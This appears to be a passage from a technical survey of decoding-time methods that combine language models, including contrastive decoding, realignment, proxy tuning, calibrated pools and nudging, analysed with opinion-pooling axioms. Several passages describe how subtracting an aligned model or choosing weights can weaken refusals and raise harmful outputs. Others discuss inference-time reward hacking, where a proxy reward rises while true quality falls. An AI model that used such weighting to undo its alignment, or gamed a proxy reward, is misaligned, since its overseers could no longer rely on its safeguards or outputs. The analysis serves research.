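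## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding uses only the ratio L/S, while emulated fine-tuning combines L/S with T/S. Contrastive decoding involves no aligned model, so it has no source of good values to add to L. But the effect of a negative weight on a pool is easier to see in contrastive decoding than in proxy tuning, which also subtracts S.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that large models make the same kinds of mistake as small ones, such as repeating themselves or drifting off the subject, but less often. A token that L rates much higher than S does is therefore more likely to reflect something that only L has learned. They score each token by

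log L(x) − log S(x)

and search for the continuation with the highest total score. A token is eligible only if L(x) is at least α times the probability of L's most likely token, with α set to 0.1. Exponentiating the score gives L(x)/S(x), which has the form of a geometric pool, except that S has a weight of −1.

In their tests, L had up to 13 billion parameters and S about 0.1 billion, and all the models are now long out of date. Human judges preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as ordinary sampling from L's most likely tokens for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. A wider gap in size between L and S gave better text, up to a point. When Li and colleagues replaced S with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, quality fell because the trigram model's mistakes had little in common with L's. The method also did badly at summarising, where a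 small model's most likely output is already good and subtracting it removes something useful.

### Weights that sum to zero or to one

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave L a weight of 1 + β and S a weight of −β:

P(x) ∝ L(x) · (L(x)/S(x))^β.

They usually set β to 0.5. This is the formula for proxy tuning with L in T's place and an exponent on the ratio. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) calls the two versions "original" and "improved", and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still defines the method by the improved weights and the same kind of cutoff. In the running example they give similar results:

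| | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless | Ratio of A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Original | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Improved, β = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 17.7 |

Both versions make the clumsy answer much less likely, but the harmful one still has a probability of about a third. This is slightly below L's 0.40 only because S happens to give B a higher probability than A, while L does the reverse, and the subtraction amplifies this difference.

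The two versions differ more when the models agree. If L and S both equal P, the original formula gives P/P = 1, so all eligible tokens become equally likely. The improved formula gives P^(1+β) · P^(−β), which is P again. If both models update on the same evidence ℓ, it cancels out of the original formula, whereas the improved formula multiplies by it exactly once. The original version therefore violates unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity, while the improved version satisfies both before the cutoff is applied. The cutoff breaks both properties because it removes less likely tokens even from a unanimous P, and evidence can change which tokens are eligible.

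This could matter a great deal for safety if both models are aligned. Suppose each refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Compliance just passes the cutoff of 0.09, so sampling from the original formula gives a refusal only half the time. The improved formula keeps the probability of refusal at 0.9. For the same reason, an instruction to be careful has no effect in the original formula if it appears in both prompts and changes both models' probabilities by the same factors.

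Li and colleagues went further in their GPT-2 experiments, dividing the small model's logits by 0.5, which doubles its weight to −2. The weights then sum to −1, so if both models give the same distribution P, the result is proportional to 1/P and the least likely eligible token ranks highest. When they used the same model in both roles, the text was highly repetitive. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because they searched for the highest-scoring text instead of sampling, and they normally gave the small model less of the prompt.

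### What pooling theory allows

With a negative weight on S, a token becomes less likely in the pool when S gives it more probability. The theory doesn't forbid this, though it looks strange in a rule for merging opinions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, worked out which rules are externally Bayesian. In their survey, Koliander and colleagues explain that when such a rule also pools each outcome separately, up to normalisation, it can have negative weights for discrete outcomes but not for probability densities over a continuous quantity.

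In the continuous case, suppose L and S are bell curves with the same centre and β is 0.5. If S's variance is at most a third of L's, L^1.5 / S^0.5 does not shrink in the tails, so the area under it is infinite and it cannot be normalised. A decoder can always normalise, because its vocabulary is finite and a softmax gives every token some probability, but the ratios can still be enormous wherever S is close to zero.

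Negative weights work less well in a linear pool. With weights of 1.5 on L and −0.5 on S, the running example gives A 0.65, B 0.45 and C −0.10. These values sum to one, but C's value is negative, so it can't be a probability. A developer would have to set it to zero and rescale the others, and the result would no longer be a linear pool.

S makes more sense as a prior here, as it did in proxy tuning. The ratio R = L/S represents whatever L has learned beyond S. L is then S · R, and the improved pool is S · R^(1+β). With β at 0.5, L's extra evidence counts one and a half times as much in the pool as it does in L. Allard gives a general form of this rule in lecture slides, where the prior gets a negative weight when the weights on the opinions total more than one. The general rule is externally Bayesian whatever the weights are.

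The original pool is R alone, so it discards the prior and ranks tokens only by how far L's probability exceeds S's. People make a corresponding error, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, when they judge a possibility by the strength of the evidence for it and ignore how improbable it was to begin with.

### Large ratios between tiny probabilities

Suppose L gives a sensible token 0.6 and S gives it 0.3, while a meaningless token gets 0.001 from L and 0.00001 from S. The ratios are 2 and 100, so the original formula without a cutoff makes the meaningless token fifty times as likely as the sensible one. The improved formula with β at 0.5 is safer, giving the sensible token 0.85 and the meaningless one 0.01 before normalisation. But a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and a hundred meaningless ones like this would together outweigh the sensible one. If β is above about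 1.6, one such token outweighs the sensible one by itself.

Li and colleagues describe a real case in which the right continuation was "1961". L gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but S gave it less than one in ten trillion, so "NetMessage" scored far higher than "1961".

The cutoff rules out such cases. In the invented example, a token needs a probability of at least 0.06, a tenth of 0.6, so the token at 0.001 is excluded. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, their score for how closely the generated text resembled human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

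The cutoff also protects easy predictions. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero and many bad continuations would score higher. But none of them can have even a tenth of that probability, so only one token is eligible. With α at 0.1, this happens whenever L's most likely token has a probability above 10/11, or about 0.91. The original version can produce good text even though it fails unanimity preservation, because the cutoff stops the subtraction from affecting the choice where L is most confident.

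In pooling terms, only L has a veto, which it applies to every token outside its shortlist. O'Brien and Lewis checked whether the shortlist alone explained the method's benefits. They sampled many solutions to each arithmetic word problem and took the majority answer. With the shortlist but no subtraction, they saw no improvement as the number of solutions grew, so most of the gain seems to come from the subtraction.

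Emulated fine-tuning carries the same risk, since it multiplies T by L/S. Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler remedy. They applied the ratio only to the most likely tokens under T, those making up 95% or 90% of its probability, and set it to 1 for the rest, which left them at T's own probabilities. There were 0.300 factual errors per prompt without truncation, 0.289 at 95% and 0.352 at 90%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement at 95% is too small to mean much. The result at 90% may be worse because the stricter limit also discarded ratios for facts that L had learned and T had not, though the figures alone can't confirm this.

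No cutoff removes every misleading ratio. A token with probability 0.07 in L passes when L's most likely token has 0.6. If S gives these tokens 0.001 and 0.3, the ratios are 70 and 2, and the original version scores the first token much higher even though L gives it about a ninth of the probability. Raising α would exclude that token, but also exclude good alternatives and make the text less varied.

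### Guessing what a larger model would do

Chang, Peng and colleagues, in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a reason to count L's extra evidence more than once. Suppose each token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. S and L are two points on that line, and the improved formula continues it:

z(x) = z_L(x) + β · (z_L(x) − z_S(x)).

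The result is the logit of an imaginary model whose size is L's size multiplied by (L's size / S's size)^β. For O'Brien and Lewis's main pair, with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and β = 0.5, that size is about 430 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues state the theorem with weights of 1 and −1/T, where T is a temperature above 1, not the tuned model. Their version ranks tokens in the same order as this one when β = 1/(T − 1), but its probabilities are flatter because its weights sum to less than 1.

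On this account, contrastive decoding can only predict what more pretraining scale would bring. It works to the extent that the straight lines are realistic, and they often aren't. In one example, Chang and colleagues state that invertebrates lack a backbone and that bees are flying invertebrates, then ask which animals can fly without a backbone. Both models rank "bees" first, but only L also treats "invertebrates" as a plausible answer. The logit for "invertebrates" therefore rises steeply between S and L, and extending the straight line puts it above the logit for "bees", although many invertebrates cannot fly. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". The unanimity failure of the original weights is its extreme form, but the improved weights can also cause it when the models agree on the best answer and disagree about a rarer one.

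Losses on tests of factual knowledge fit this account. O'Brien and Lewis found that contrastive decoding with β at 0.5 lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.9% on trivia questions and from 60.0% to 57.8% on a multiple-choice science test. Chang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters on science questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability.

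| | Question only | Question and facts |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion model alone | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| Curved extrapolation | 7.77 | 5.02 |
| 12-billion model alone | 7.61 | 4.78 |

Subtraction helped on hard questions but did almost nothing once the facts made the answer obvious. The third row is Chang and colleagues' own method. They track each token's probability across several models of intermediate size, fit a curve that levels off, and retrain S so that subtracting it from L gives the predicted limit. A probability that is already high then stays high. The method needs a family of models trained on the same data, which many developers don't release.

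Training data matter for the plain method too. Chang and colleagues point out that if S was trained on different texts from L, the subtraction reverses whatever bias S has. For example, a small model that mentions one politician unusually often will push the pool towards that politician's rival.

Contrastive decoding would also reduce caution if a developer subtracted T, the aligned small model, instead of S. In the running example, the ratio L/T is 20 for the harmful answer, B, and below 2 for the others, so the original formula raises the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.92. A small model that is more cautious than the large one is a bad choice for subtraction, however weak it is in other respects.

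### How much subtraction a model tolerates

O'Brien and Lewis measured how β affects the percentage of arithmetic word problems solved, using greedy decoding and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as S.

| Size of L | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
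| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

A moderate β helped every model, but at β = 1 the largest one did worse than with no subtraction. That model also had the widest gap to S, so its ratios were probably the most extreme. Subtracting a 7-billion-parameter model from the 65-billion-parameter one reduced accuracy, even though the two were closer in size.

The gain came from reasoning more than from calculation. In 100 problems that O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand, subtraction reduced misunderstandings from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but raised arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. These counts are small, but performance also fell slightly in a separate test on standalone sums. Both models have learned a lot of simple arithmetic, and subtraction discounts what they share. The pool also copied less from the question, a habit that is presumably stronger in small models.

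Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, do without a separate small model. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. They use the prediction after the first pass as S and the final prediction as L, with the improved weights. Both predictions come from the same network and the same training, which avoids the problem of mismatched data. With a fixed β of 0.5, a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model's success rate on 30 competition problems rose from 61.9% to 70.6%. A different looped model's success rate on the same problems fell from 64.8% to 61.9%.

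The best β depended on the task. Gains peaked at about 0.5 when the models only had to score the options in multiple-choice questions. For writing answers or code, Liu and colleagues recommend 0.2 to 0.3, because a changed token early in the text affects every later one. A 1.4-billion-parameter model lost 8 points on arithmetic word problems at β = 0.8 and 20 points at β = 1. The reasoning models still did well on competition problems at 0.5, so the recommended range is not a firm limit.

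Subtraction helps mostly where L is undecided. Liu and colleagues sorted one set of multiple-choice questions by the gap between the top two options in the final prediction. Across four models, subtracting an early prediction from the final one added between 6.4 and 13.3 points on the least confident fifth of the questions and at most 0.4 on the most confident fifth. The gain depended more on how much the early prediction differed from the final one than on how weak it was. In one model, the predictions after the first and second passes were about equally inaccurate, but the second agreed more often with the final prediction, and subtracting it gave little more than half the gain from subtracting the first.

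They therefore tried varying the strength from token to token:

β = β_max · (1 − (p₁ − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of L's two most likely tokens. This works like a gradual version of the cutoff, since the subtraction fades as L becomes more certain. It raised the 2.6-billion-parameter model's score on the competition problems further, to 73.3%. The weights still total one at every token, so two identical predictions leave the pool unchanged. But external Bayesianity no longer holds, because evidence that reaches both predictions can alter the gap between L's leading tokens, and with it the strength of the subtraction.

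## Choosing the weights: realignment and calibrated pools

Contrastive decoding can help or hurt depending on β, and every weighted product needs some such setting. Its meaning is easiest to see without L, when a decoder combines only a model and its tuned version. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give T's logits a weight of λ and S's logits a weight of 1 − λ:

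P(x) ∝ S(x)^(1−λ) · T(x)^λ = S(x) · (T(x)/S(x))^λ.

The result is S at λ = 0, T at λ = 1, and a geometric pool of the two for values in between. When λ is above 1, S has a negative weight and the pool goes beyond T in the direction that tuning moved S. In the running example, the probability of the harmful answer B is 0.30 at λ = 0, 0.09 at 0.5, 0.02 at 1 and 0.001 at 2.

If tuning reached its optimum, λ has an exact meaning. As in emulated fine-tuning, T/S is then proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from S. Raising this ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr/β). The pool becomes

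P(x) ∝ S(x) · exp(r(x) / (β/λ)),

which is the optimum for the same reward with a penalty of β/λ. Setting λ to 2 therefore gives the model that developers would get by retraining with half the penalty, and setting it to 0.5 corresponds to twice the penalty. The proof applies when x is a whole text. A decoder renormalises after every token, so in practice it only approximates the retrained model.

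The same algebra covers several rewards. If developers tune S separately for each reward, they can multiply the tuned models with weights λ₁, …, λₙ and give S a weight of 1 − (λ₁ + … + λₙ). This is the general family of pools that Koliander and colleagues define, with S as the fixed distribution.

### Adjusting the penalty without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested realignment on models that are now long out of date. In one test, they tuned a summariser with a penalty of β = 0.1, then tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10. Some settings above 1 did better when a language model was used as the judge, and retraining with a smaller penalty confirmed that the original one was too strong. But realignment approximated retraining less closely as λ grew. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected, and the realigned and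 retrained models differed more on this measure at high λ.

Very high values of λ also damaged the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr-7B gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but its words began to run together. Another model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding anything. It invented claims when λ was close to zero and did the task well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the list word for word with stray characters in between.

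The best argument for a weight below 1 comes from Zephyr-7B's arithmetic scores. Tuning raised its score on misleading questions from 43.6% to 57.5% but cut its score on arithmetic word problems from 36.5% to 12.7%. Tests with realignment suggested that λ = 0.5 would give up little chat quality, so Liu and colleagues retrained the model with twice the penalty. The new model scored 54.7% on the misleading questions and 30.0% on arithmetic, keeping about 80% of the gain with about 27% of the loss. Its chat score was 7.23 out of 10, down from 7.37. Realignment doubles the time and memory needed for decoding, so the most practical approach may be to use it to find a good penalty and then retrain once.

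### A strength setting for proxy tuning

Replacing the first S with L gives proxy tuning with an adjustable strength α:

P(x) ∝ L(x) · (T(x)/S(x))^α.

If L would have learned the same reward as the small model, this is L tuned with a penalty of β/α. Liu and colleagues keep α at 1 in their main proxy-tuning experiments, but they report that an optional strength setting lets users trade one quality of the text smoothly against another. The running example gives these results:

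| α | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless | Ratio of A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (L alone) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 6.1 |

Raising α looks like pure gain here, but only because T/S ranks the three answers correctly.

The weights on L, T and S are 1, α and −α, which still sum to one, so the pool keeps unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity for any α. Individualwise Bayesianity requires that evidence ℓ that updates only one model multiply the pool by ℓ. This holds for L, but evidence that updates only T multiplies the pool by ℓ^α, so the axiom fails for T unless α is 1. At α = 0.5 the pool discounts evidence that only T has, and at α = 2 it counts that evidence twice.

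A discount makes sense if L already has the same information, but α discounts duplicated and new information alike. In the earlier example of a renamed software function, the pool at α = 1 gave the new name a probability of 0.36 instead of the correct 0.63 because it counted old web code twice. Cutting α to 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.30 because it also discounts the specialist material that favoured the new name.

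### Reliability and correlation

The axioms barely constrain the choice of weights. Any positive weights on L and T that sum to one give a geometric pool with the same properties. The best weights depend on how reliable each model is and on whether the models make the same mistakes.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* works this out for questions with two possible answers. Let dᵢ be the log odds that model i gives to the correct answer, so that dᵢ is positive when the model favours it. Suppose that, over many questions, these log odds follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The pool's log odds are w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ, and greedy decoding is right whenever this sum is positive. That happens most often when the sum's mean is as large as possible relative to its standard deviation, which requires

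w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ.

The accuracy is then Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the models' errors are uncorrelated, each model's weight is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, so the most weight goes to models that favour correct answers strongly and consistently.

When errors are correlated, the best weight can be negative. Suppose the log odds have a mean of 1 for L and 0.5 for S, both with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, L is right 84% of the time and S is right 69% of the time.

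| Correlation between L and S | Best weights, L to S | Accuracy of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 0 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 2 to −1 | 87% |

At a correlation of 0.5, S adds nothing to the pool. Above that, S is more informative about L's errors than about the answer, so subtracting it removes some of that error. This gives contrastive decoding a statistical justification that the axioms don't provide. It also fits Li and colleagues' poor results with a trigram model, whose mistakes had little in common with L's.

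Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer ranks first, so accuracy alone cannot settle what the weights should add up to. Accurate probabilities can. Take n equally reliable models whose probabilities are each correct when read alone, and let every pair of them have correlation ρ. If the starting odds are even and the log odds follow mirror-image normal distributions for the two answers, each model's weight should be

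1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With no correlation, every weight is 1 and the pool is the plain product. As the correlation approaches 1, the weights approach 1/n and the pool approaches the equally weighted geometric pool. Dietrich and List's choice between private and shared information is therefore a matter of degree in this model. Two models with a correlation of 0.5 should each get a weight of two thirds, and this pool satisfies neither unanimity preservation nor individualwise Bayesianity.

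Correlated errors also limit how much adding models improves a pool's accuracy. If one model is right 84% of the time, a pool of four equally good models with independent errors is right 98% of the time, and adding more would bring it close to 100%. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 90%, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%. Models from one family share much of their training data, so adding more of them to a pool may improve its accuracy only a little.

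### Learning weights from checked answers

Developers rarely know these means and correlations, but they can learn weights from questions with known answers. The SLOP algorithm first has one model write many candidate answers to each of a few hundred questions. Every model in the pool scores every candidate, and a trusted check, such as comparison with the known solution, marks each one right or wrong. The weights all start at 1, and the algorithm adjusts them by gradient ascent, making small changes that raise the probability of selecting a right answer. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit. For a new question, the same model writes the candidates and the pool selects one.

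To measure the effect of a wrong reward, researchers paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward that favoured incorrect answers at a rate they could set. They calibrated the two weights on 200 multiple-choice science questions and tested them on 4,041 others. LLaVA alone got 63.4% right when sampling and 66.1% with greedy decoding. The calibrated pool generally did better than either the model or the reward alone.

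When the researchers did not allow the reward's weight to be negative, calibration reduced it to zero once the reward's accuracy fell to 40%, about the level of guessing, and the pool was then only as accurate as LLaVA alone. Without that restriction, the weight became negative and accuracy rose again, because a reward that is wrong more often than chance helps to rule out answers.

This protection depends on the trusted check. A developer can verify answers to science questions, but judging whether an answer is harmful is much harder, and mistakes in those judgements would distort the weights.

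The other experiment pooled four small language models on arithmetic word problems, again with 200 questions for calibration. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over different numbers of candidates. The "best simple choice" takes the candidate with the highest score from one model, or the highest sum of scores, whichever did best in hindsight.

| Model writing the candidates | One sample | Equal weights | Weights from Σ⁻¹μ | Calibrated weights | Best simple choice |
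|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 43.4 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Calibration clearly beat equal weights when a weaker model wrote the candidates, but most of the improvement over a single sample was available without it. Compared with the best simple choice, calibration added between 1.4 and 3.4 points for the three weaker writers and nothing for Phi. When Qwen2 wrote the candidates, the learned weights were 35.0 for Phi, 1.9 for Qwen3, −2.4 for Qwen2 and −9.4 for Gemma. The pool therefore mostly followed Phi, its strongest member, which may explain why calibration helped only the weaker writers. Phi alone was right 81.5% of the time, so a developer who has Phi should let it write the answers.

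The formula Σ⁻¹μ worked well for two of the weaker writers but failed for Gemma. The researchers suspect that Gemma's covariance matrix was nearly impossible to invert reliably, so small errors in estimating it became large errors in the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version that ignored the correlations avoided this problem and still scored only 47.1%, well below equal weights.

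### When more strength makes answers worse

A single flaw in T/S can make a high α harmful instead of helpful. Suppose the running example has a fourth answer, D, an empty apology. L gives it with probability 0.01, taken from A's probability, and tuning made it six times as likely in the small model.

| α | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless | D: empty apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
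| 0 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.41 | below 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

As α increases, probability first moves from B to A. Once B has almost none left, further increases mostly move probability from A to D. A's probability peaks near α = 1, although the average implicit reward keeps rising.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score used to steer a model, from the true reward, which is the quality the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when, past some steering strength, the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The paper's main theorem is that, under certain conditions on how strength shifts the distribution, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or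 falls and then rises as strength increases. The theorem covers pools of the form L × (T/S)^α, with log(T/S) as the proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose four answers have T/S ratios of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and L gives the last three probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². If only the second and fourth answers are good, the chance of a good answer rises, falls and rises again, from 0.01 at α = 0 to 0.83 at 3, 0.17 at 5 and 0.99 at 8. Expected true reward changes direction at most once as α increases if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy increases. Otherwise, a developer who raises α until quality drops may stop at a lower peak.

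For any such pool, the slope of the curve at a given α is the covariance between the true reward and log(T/S) under the pool at that α. Raising α therefore helps as long as the pool's better answers at that α tend to have higher implicit reward. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for a method that draws several answers and picks one at random, favouring those with high proxy scores. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find where the slope is zero. Like SLOP, it needs a trusted source of true scores, but only once. It adjusts only the weight on the reward and keeps that weight from going negative, so it could not have exploited the misleading reward in the LLaVA experiment.

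In one test, the proxy matched the true reward except for the top 5% of answers, which it ranked in reverse. When the program always picked the answer with the highest proxy score, the true reward rose at first but eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, because the picks became concentrated in that 5%. With around 50 candidates or more, the tuned random choice gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest score.

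Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, found a similar pattern in image generators. These models start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, computing a velocity at each step that determines how the picture changes. Multiplying by a ratio of probabilities becomes an addition of velocities:

v = v_L + w · (v_T − v_S),

where w plays the part of α. They call the method AlignGraft. Using a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter models at w = 2, they raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for depicting the requested objects correctly from 0.68 to 0.90. The tuned small model scored 0.93.

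Xie and colleagues then varied w from 0.5 to 8 for most of their measures. Five of the six scores rose and then fell, while the score for legible text levelled off. Scores for human preference and correct composition peaked when w was about 2 to 4. At higher values, the pictures showed the shortcuts that each reward encouraged, such as garish colours or a plain white background. They used w = 1 to steer video models and did not publish a similar sweep for video.

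One of the scores that fell was PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, even though the small model had been tuned with PickScore as its reward. In an exact pool, the average implicit reward never falls as strength increases, because its slope is a variance, which cannot be negative. The ratio must therefore have stopped tracking the reward that produced it, so a mismatch between that reward and what people like cannot be the only cause of the decline. Xie and colleagues explain that the ratio is reliable only for pictures that both the large and small models could plausibly produce, and strong steering can produce pictures outside that range.

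### A different strength for each token

Fixed weights apply the same correction everywhere, including at tokens where tuning has nothing useful to add. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, choose α afresh for every token, which is a gentler step than handing single tokens to one model. They assume that tuning should move L as far as it moved S. At each token, their program tries values of α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one that minimises

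(D(P‖L) − D(T‖S))² + (D(L‖P) − D(S‖T))²,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and P the resulting pool.

In the running example, this rule sets α to 0.8 and gives B a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.03 at α = 1. The rule weakens the correction because L gives B more probability than S did, so the full ratio would move L further than it moved S. But a model that starts out more harmful ought to move further. The rule also doesn't fix the overshoot that imitation can cause. In the earlier example of polite openings, the target set by the training data was 90%, and the full ratio took L from 50% to 99%. Matching the distances sets α to 1.1, which pushes L slightly higher.

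The rule did better than a constant strength in experiments. Fan and colleagues used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters as L, and small models tuned for each task. The scores below are averages over arithmetic, misleading questions, trivia, summarising and general knowledge.

| | Small models with 1.1 billion parameters | Small models with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| L alone | 29.9 | 29.9 |
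| T alone | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| Pool with α = 1 | 31.7 | 44.4 |
| Pool with α chosen at each token | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| L tuned directly | 47.8 | 47.8 |

The method also beat constant strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, and it took only about 5% longer than ordinary proxy tuning. Fan and colleagues say that it closes 96.4% of the gap to direct tuning when the small models have 7 billion parameters, but that figure is the pool's score divided by the directly tuned model's score. If the gap is measured from L's own score, the pool closes about 90% of it, compared with 81% for proxy tuning at α = 1 and 80% for the small tuned model on its own.

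The three weights still sum to one at each token, so the rule preserves unanimity. It is not externally Bayesian, because evidence shared by all three models changes the distances and therefore α. A more practical weakness is that the rule does not account for whether T is right. Whenever tuning has changed the small model's prediction, the rule is designed to move L by a similar amount. On general knowledge, L alone scored 51.3%. Steering it with the 1.1-billion-parameter pair lowered the score to 39.9% at α = 1 and to 48.3% with α chosen at each token.

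## Letting the aligned model take over at uncertain tokens

The methods so far mix the models' probabilities, even if, as in Fan and colleagues' version of proxy tuning, the strength of the mixing changes from token to token. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, switch between two models instead. The large base model L writes until it becomes unsure, and then the small aligned model T supplies a word. The procedure has three steps:

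1. L computes its next-token distribution. If its most likely token has a probability of at least γ, a threshold usually set at 0.3 or 0.4, L writes that token and the step repeats.
2. If the probability is below γ, T reads the request and the answer so far, and drafts up to 16 tokens.
3. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the program adds all of it and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word of the draft and returns to L.

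T supplies a whole word because L can continue a partial word badly. When T supplied only the token "Sure", Llama 2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Exchanging whole words also lets the method combine models that divide text into different tokens. The method doesn't need S, and an efficient version takes about 15% longer than running L alone.

### One dictator per token

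As a pooling rule, nudging makes one model a dictator at each token, and L's own distribution decides which:

P(x) = L(x) if L's highest probability is at least γ, and P(x) = T(x) otherwise.

In the running example, L's highest probability is 0.50. If γ is 0.4, the pool is L, which gives the harmful answer B a probability of 0.40. If γ is 0.6, the pool is T, whose most likely answer is C, the clumsy one. No threshold gives a distribution that is both skilled and safe, because the rule can only return L or T. Any benefit has to come from alternating between the models over a longer text.

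*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching between models works well if at least one of them has a good next token at every possible point in a text. If that token lowers the achievable reward by at most Δ on average, a program that always picks the model offering it loses at most N · Δ over an answer of N tokens. Switching can't help where neither model has a good next token, so the paper's method adds the logits of another trained model to those of the chosen one, which makes it a product of distributions again.

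Nudging preserves unanimity when the program samples its tokens, since two identical models give the same distribution whichever one is used. The drafting step disturbs this slightly because the program keeps a draft that ends but redraws most of one that doesn't, which favours short endings. A fixed dictatorship also satisfies eventwise independence and external Bayesianity, but nudging satisfies neither because L's distribution determines which model is the dictator.

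Eventwise independence fails because the pool's probability of complying with a request depends on how L divides its own probability among opening words. Suppose L would comply 90% of the time, divided equally among three opening words. Its highest token probability is 0.3, so T takes over if γ is 0.4. If L instead put the whole 90% on one opening word, its highest probability would be 0.9 and T would have no influence.

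External Bayesianity fails for a similar reason. Dietrich and List note that the weights in a geometric pool may depend on the opinions as long as shared evidence can't change the weights, but in nudging it can. Suppose γ is 0.6, L gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and T gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both models then receive evidence that is twice as likely under the second token.

| Order | Model in charge | Probability of the first token |
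|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | L, at 0.7 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.54 |
| Update, then pool | T, because L has dropped to 0.54 | 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6) = 0.11 |

Applying a politeness score to both models could therefore produce very different text from applying it to the finished pool. Individualwise Bayesianity also fails, because evidence given only to T has no effect while L is above the threshold.

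### Why uncertainty is a useful signal

Nudging relies on the observations that tuning changes few tokens and that L tends to be unsure at those tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests and checked how its untuned version ranked each token. The untuned model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words that set the style, such as "Here" and "However", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The tuned and untuned models differed most near the start of an answer.

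Fei and colleagues then found that over 80% of the tokens outside the top three fall below a threshold of 0.5, compared with only 11% of all tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration*, a 2025 paper, repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models and reported that most of the small model's interventions come early in the answer. This makes sense because an answer can open in many ways, and L's probability is spread among them. The failure of eventwise independence is useful here because it lets T take over where the wording is open.

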